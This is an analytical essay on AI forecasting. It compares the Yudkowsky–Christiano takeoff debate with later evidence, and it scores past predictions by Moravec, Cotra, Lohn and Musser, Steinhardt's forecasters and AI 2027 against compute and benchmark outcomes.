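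The jump was much less clear in general ability. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that the writer Ramez Naam calculated that Mythos broke the trend for Anthropic's models but not for the industry. Anthropic had been well behind OpenAI and was now slightly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed that the comparison was meaningful.

Yudkowsky's side can point out that the available tests don't cover the skill that alarmed people most. Wiblin notes that there is no good benchmark for finding serious, previously unknown flaws in important software. People couldn't have foreseen that skill from a smooth index of other security skills. Wiblin also suggests that people had paid too little attention to AI hacking earlier in the year, and that Mythos Preview made them notice a change already under way. If so, part of the surprise came from neglecting the trend rather than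 from a break in it.

On balance, Mythos Preview supports Christiano's view on the size of the jump. It also supports Yudkowsky's view on how little the curve could predict, since nobody could use it to tell at what point a developer would consider a model too dangerous for general release.

### Evidence from Google DeepMind

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

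Six weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities.

The two statements can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI assistance may be keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. The effect of AI assistance could also still be small. If AI did 12% of the research instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.14 times as fast, which would be hard to see in an index. An index is better evidence than an interview, because an executive has reasons to make the company's progress sound exciting. But this index covers only one company, and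 METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

Steady progress is weak evidence against a future break, because both sides expect it for now. Alexander points out that Yudkowsky also predicts steady growth until everyone suddenly dies. Suppose one forecaster gives a break a 10% chance each year and another gives it 1%. A year without a break favours the second forecaster by only 1.1 to 1, and ten such years by 2.6 to 1. A single break would favour the first by 10 to 1.

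### What would count against each side

Some observations would still be awkward for one side or the other.

| Observation | Whose view it would weaken | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World output doubles within a year, with no four-year doubling before it | Christiano's | Output doubles about every 25 years |
| World output doubles over four years before any faster doubling | Yudkowsky's | The same |
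| Explosive growth begins while AI earns far less than trillions of dollars a year | Christiano's | Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in half a year |
| A large jump on a measure that developers had worked hard to improve | Christiano's and AI Impacts' | Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead in one skill |
| AI gives moderate help with AI research for years without a runaway | Yudkowsky's | AI has helped researchers write code since about 2021 |
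| A language model builds a billion-dollar company with no human help | Byrnes's | Public models manage software tasks of up to 27 hours half the time |

AI's help with research is the strongest evidence so far against Yudkowsky's prediction. He expected a very short interval between AI that is mediocre at improving AI and AI that is great at it, but the mediocre stage has arguably lasted five years. He could answer that writing code for human researchers isn't self-improvement in his sense, and that the interval begins only when AI can do all of the work. Christiano's side would then ask how to recognise that moment in advance.

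The tests based on world output are the clearest, but their results would come only after the economy had changed drastically. Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their 2021 conversation looking for something they could check sooner. They took another three months to settle on a bet about whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Yudkowsky thought a win was only slightly more likely than Christiano did.

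## Scoring past forecasts made from hardware trends

Older forecasts are quicker to check than new bets because many of their dates have passed. Most combine predictions about available computing power and what AI will do with it with a date. Any of these three parts can be right while the others are wrong, so a single verdict on a forecast leaves out most of what one could learn from it.

### How to score a forecast

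The input score is either the ratio of actual computing power to the forecast amount, or how many years early or late that amount arrived.

A forecast's claim about ability can be scored by checking what AI can do once the predicted amount of computing power exists, whatever year that happens. A forecaster who fails this test misjudged what AI could do with that much computing power, and better data on chips wouldn't have helped.

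It is best to score the date last, because errors in the other two predictions can cancel out and make the predicted date look better than it was. A single outcome can't prove a probability wrong, but a reviewer can compare it with the probabilities other people gave. It also helps to compare every forecast with a simple baseline, such as "nothing will change".

Critics often merge predictions about hardware with predictions about AI. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a fictional version of the roboticist Hans Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010. Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* gave that date for hardware instead. It predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations a second, his estimate for a human brain, before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Virginia Tech built a supercomputer of about that speed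 in 2003, using 1,100 Apple computers, for roughly $5 million. The 2010 date was therefore seven years too cautious for hardware, though it would have been badly wrong as a forecast of strong AI.

### Moravec's price for a brain

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, argued that AI was making poor progress because its computers were about a million times too weak. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly," comparing AI researchers to early aircraft designers, who had struggled to perfect wings while their engines were too weak.

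Moravec got the factor of a million by comparing human vision with the PDP-10, a common computer in AI laboratories. He estimated that the visual system did 1.6 million times as much work per second. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years, but he expected it to fall a hundredfold over the next five years, as cheap processors were sold to a mass market, and another tenfold in the five years after that. He therefore predicted that a million dollars would buy the computing power of a human brain by 1986.

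By Moravec's own later figures, a typical workstation of the mid-1980s cost about $10,000 and was roughly as fast as a PDP-10. A million dollars therefore bought the computing power of about a hundred PDP-10s, not the million he had forecast. The hardware he had described became available at that price around 2001, some 15 years late, and even then nobody could make it think like a person.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had warned about this in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more computing power. He thought existing computers might manage it if people programmed them well enough, which nobody has done. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase, and this part of his reply has held up best.

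Moravec tried again in 1998. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he started from the retina, whose work robot vision programs could imitate:

1. The retina detects edges or motion at a million points, ten times a second.
2. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

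As a check, Moravec calculated that Deep Blue, which had just beaten world chess champion Garry Kasparov, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS. That would match Kasparov if he could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since Moravec chose the thirtieth to make the numbers match.

Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, before 2030. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card released in 2025, performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 32-bit numbers. Its list price is $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money, which is the price he had in mind for a robot's brain. The rest of the computer costs extra, and an instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP. Still, the forecast required cheap computers to become more than 100,000 times as fast, and they did so on schedule.

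Moravec didn't expect human-level machines to arrive as soon as the hardware did. His *Rise of the Robots*, written a year later, used the same computing speed but said that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. That forecast can't be scored yet.

His main mistake in 1998 was underestimating the computation needed for training. He foresaw that manufacturers would train a robot's software on big computers and then copy it to small ones, and guessed that the big ones might be 1,000 times as powerful. The 100,000 Blackwell chips that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra are about 2.5 million times as fast as his home computer. At full speed, that computer would have needed 100 years to train even GPT-3. Estimates based on the brain's running speed leave out most of the computation that developers turned out to need.

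Moravec also explained why AI programs may not benefit from a hardware trend. Between 1960 and 1990, general computing power grew 100,000-fold, while the typical AI program kept running at about 1 MIPS. In his replies to comments on the paper, Moravec blamed this mainly on a lack of money. Even a perfect forecast of chip prices made in 1960 could therefore have been wrong about how much of that hardware AI would use.

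### A trend that would have cost more than the US economy

In January 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published a forecast that a trend would end. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, extended OpenAI's 2018 trend, in which training compute doubled every 3.4 months, and multiplied it by the price of renting Google's chips. Carey had used a similar cost argument in 2018. At constant prices, the largest training run would have cost:

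| Date | Cost of staying on the trend | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | over $20 trillion | The entire US economy |

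Even if computation per dollar doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already.

Lohn and Musser were right, but the trend had already broken after AlphaGo Zero. They noticed that GPT-3 fell below the line, yet still described the trend as more or less uninterrupted up to that model. If the trend had continued, the largest run of September 2026 would have used about 10³¹ FLOP, 10,000 times the estimate for Astra.

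They also estimated how much compute GPT-4's training would need, assuming it would have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3. Their forecast was 450,000 days of computing at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is within a factor of two of Epoch AI's later estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The cost forecast of about $200 million was less accurate, at five times the estimated amortised cost.

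The report was weakest on what would happen after the break. Lohn and Musser expected compute to keep growing but gave no new rate, and their argument that the old rate could not continue wasn't enough to derive one. They predicted that progress would depend far more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on massive increases in compute, and advised governments to invest in talented researchers rather than simply outspend rivals on computing power. Algorithms did improve quickly, but the compute used to train the largest language models also kept growing about fivefold a year, and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware.

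The trend that Lohn and Musser extended would have brought the cost of a training run to 1% of the 2021 US economy by mid-2024. A measured growth rate would have given a much later date. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that costs rose about threefold a year (0.49 orders of magnitude) from 2009 to July 2022. If costs grew at that rate from GPT-4's $40 million, they would reach that level around 2030.

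### Biological anchors

The most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s was a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI". In a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined this as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

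Cotra's forecast starts from the computation a human brain performs. Cotra then estimated how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a neural network that does as much. Because nobody knew how to work that out, Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors, including the computation in a human childhood and the computation in the nervous systems of every animal that ever lived. Cotra weighted the anchors and, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, reserved 10% for the possibility that they were all far too low. Finally, Cotra projected how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation required, and how fast falling prices and rising budgets would let developers afford it.

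Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Nobody can score those dates yet, but the growth rates behind them are already checkable. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander uses a 2025 comparison by John Crox with data from Epoch AI:

| | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year |
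|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Training compute | 2.8-fold (implied by the other two rows) | 3.6-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra's forecasts of chip prices and company spending were close, but they left out the lengthening of training runs. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the total error came from the forecast of algorithmic progress. That share falls to about three fifths if one counts only the top five language models, because their training compute grew fivefold a year and the forecast was therefore further off on compute too.

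Alexander describes the gap between GPT-3 and human-level AI as about 12 orders of magnitude. Closing it would take 21.6 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, or 11.7 years at 10.7-fold growth. Crox put the new rates into Davidson's model, a later version of Cotra's, and got a prediction of human-level AI in 2030.

The low figure for algorithms came mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. Cotra guessed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, with a halving every two to three years, because researchers couldn't optimise directly for something nobody had built. She acknowledged in the report that she had studied this part least. Even the study's unadjusted rate would have been too pessimistic, because halving every 16 months means taking 18 years to cover 12 orders of magnitude.

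Yudkowsky objected to the whole method in 2021. He argued that when advanced AI arrives depends on the available hardware, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge, and that forecasters can graph only the first. He also argued that estimates of the hardware needed will predictably be too high if they are based on current methods, because knowledge accumulates and people find methods that need less hardware than the ones a forecaster knows about.

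He tested the report's slow rate of algorithmic progress against history. At that rate, methods from before the transformer would have needed only about twice the compute to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. He doubted this, and later work supports him because it found that the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale.

Events have so far supported Yudkowsky on the direction of the error, but not on everything he said. Alexander points out that Yudkowsky expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, and argues that none has appeared, because the scaling laws have mostly held. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that reasoning models were such a change, since they let OpenAI improve greatly on GPT-4 without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. Cotra's inputs did not include reasoning models, whether or not they count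 as a new paradigm. Yudkowsky is harder to score than Cotra because he gave no date of his own.

The two reviews also disagree about the anchors. Alexander finds that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the answer, because the high and low ones cancel out. The reply compares this to an economist who gets a sensible growth rate by averaging the effects of the Second Coming and an alien landing. It is too early to say who is right, because nobody will know how much compute transformative AI takes until someone has trained it.

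Before ChatGPT was released, Cotra (2022) revised the forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, giving transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Cotra had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative", had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen faster progress than expected.

### The contest on mathematics problems

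In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid experienced forecasters to predict AI test scores for the following years. This tested informed people's expectations while compute was growing fast, though the forecasters could use any method and did not have to rely on hardware trends.

One question concerned MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva reached 50.3% just before the deadline. Their forecast was 38 percentage points too low, only slightly better than a forecast of no progress, which would have been 43 points too low. They had expected 52% in 2025, so almost four years of predicted progress took less than one year. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on a sample of the problems.

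Google made Minerva from PaLM, its largest language model, which scored 8.8% on MATH. More training on mathematical and scientific text raised the score to 33.6%, and letting the model solve each problem many times and choosing its most common answer raised it to 50.3%. The surprise came from these two steps, so a forecaster who had known PaLM's training compute in advance would still have had little reason to expect more than 12.7%.

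The forecasters did better on the other three questions. They expected a score of 57.1% on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, and the result was 67.5%. Their forecasts were about two points too low for recognising actions in videos and about four points too high for recognising images subtly altered to fool the model.

### Forecasts from 2025

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted that the leading AI company would release a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2025. The largest known training run at that point was Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the prediction was too high by 0.3 orders of magnitude, or five months of growth at the long-run rate. But the record then hardly moved, and GPT-6 Astra was still just short of 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026. Unless another developer has kept a larger run secret, the prediction was at least ten months early.

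The scenario also predicted that AI agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best reached about 75% that summer. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2028 instead of early 2027. This grade covers only 2025, and time horizons have grown faster since.

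In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt made a forecast that underestimated the pace of progress. He extrapolated a doubling of METR's time horizon every 170 days, which implied that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years. By November 2026, the doubling time for 50% reliability was about 110 days. If the 80% horizon grows at the same pace, the forecast falls from four years to about 2.6. Some of the difference may come from METR's changes to its tasks. Greenblatt had presented the extrapolation as tentative and mentioned that growth might accelerate.

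Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes a similar correction. Its author had expected progress to be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025, but later expected it to be clearly faster.

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 is almost due, but it may never be scored conclusively, because Anthropic and its critics could both claim to have been right if they define "powerful AI" differently. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the term more precisely before giving the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

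### Inputs against abilities

| Forecast | Input predicted | Outcome | Ability predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | A brain's computing power for $1 million by 1986 | About 15 years late | Human equivalence within reach in 1986 | Far too early |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions a second in home computers before 2030 | Reached about 2025 | Machines start to rival people by 2050 (stated in 1999) | Not yet due |
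| Cotra, 2020 | Effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold | Transformative AI: 50% by 2052 | Open; Cotra moved the date earlier |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | None | | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | 3.4-month doubling ends before 2026 | Correct, but it had already ended | Progress depends much less on more compute | Mostly wrong so far |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | A run of 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2025 | At least ten months early | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | About 75% |
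| ryan_greenblatt, 2025 | None | | Time horizon doubles every 170 days | About every 110 days |

Forecasters predicted inputs better than abilities, but only if algorithmic progress is counted separately from hardware. The best predictions in the table were of how much computing a dollar would buy, and Moravec's 1998 forecast was accurate over 27 years. Cotra's forecasts of prices and budgets also held up well, but her forecast of algorithmic progress, which is also an input, was too low by more than a factor of two every year. Moravec's 1976 forecast was too optimistic about hardware prices because he expected the trend to speed up.

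Moravec in 1976 and *AI 2027* overestimated how fast AI would progress, while Cotra, the contest's forecasters on MATH, and Greenblatt underestimated it. Since 2020, underestimates have been more common in this group, usually because developers found ways to get more from their compute than the forecaster had allowed for. Seven forecasts are too few to justify adding a fixed correction to the next one.

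### Why famous forecasts mislead

People remember forecasts that came true, failed spectacularly or started a long argument, and they have forgotten thousands of duller ones. The share of correct forecasts in this table is therefore weak evidence of how reliable such forecasts are in general.

The same selection happens within one person's work. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) credits Moravec with the insight that AI improves as researchers get faster hardware, and warns that people who bet against him have tended to miss the big trends. Albanie discusses the 1976 essay at length but leaves out its failed prediction that the gap would close in ten years.

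The forecasts in the table are not independent either. Davidson built on Cotra's model, and many of these forecasters read each other's work and used the same few datasets. An error in one study of algorithmic progress can therefore make several forecasts wrong together, and readers could have mistaken their agreement beforehand for confirmation.

Steinhardt's forecasting contest is less prone to selection bias because its four questions were fixed in advance and all were scored. But people mostly repeat the result for the MATH benchmark, where the forecast was by far the furthest off.
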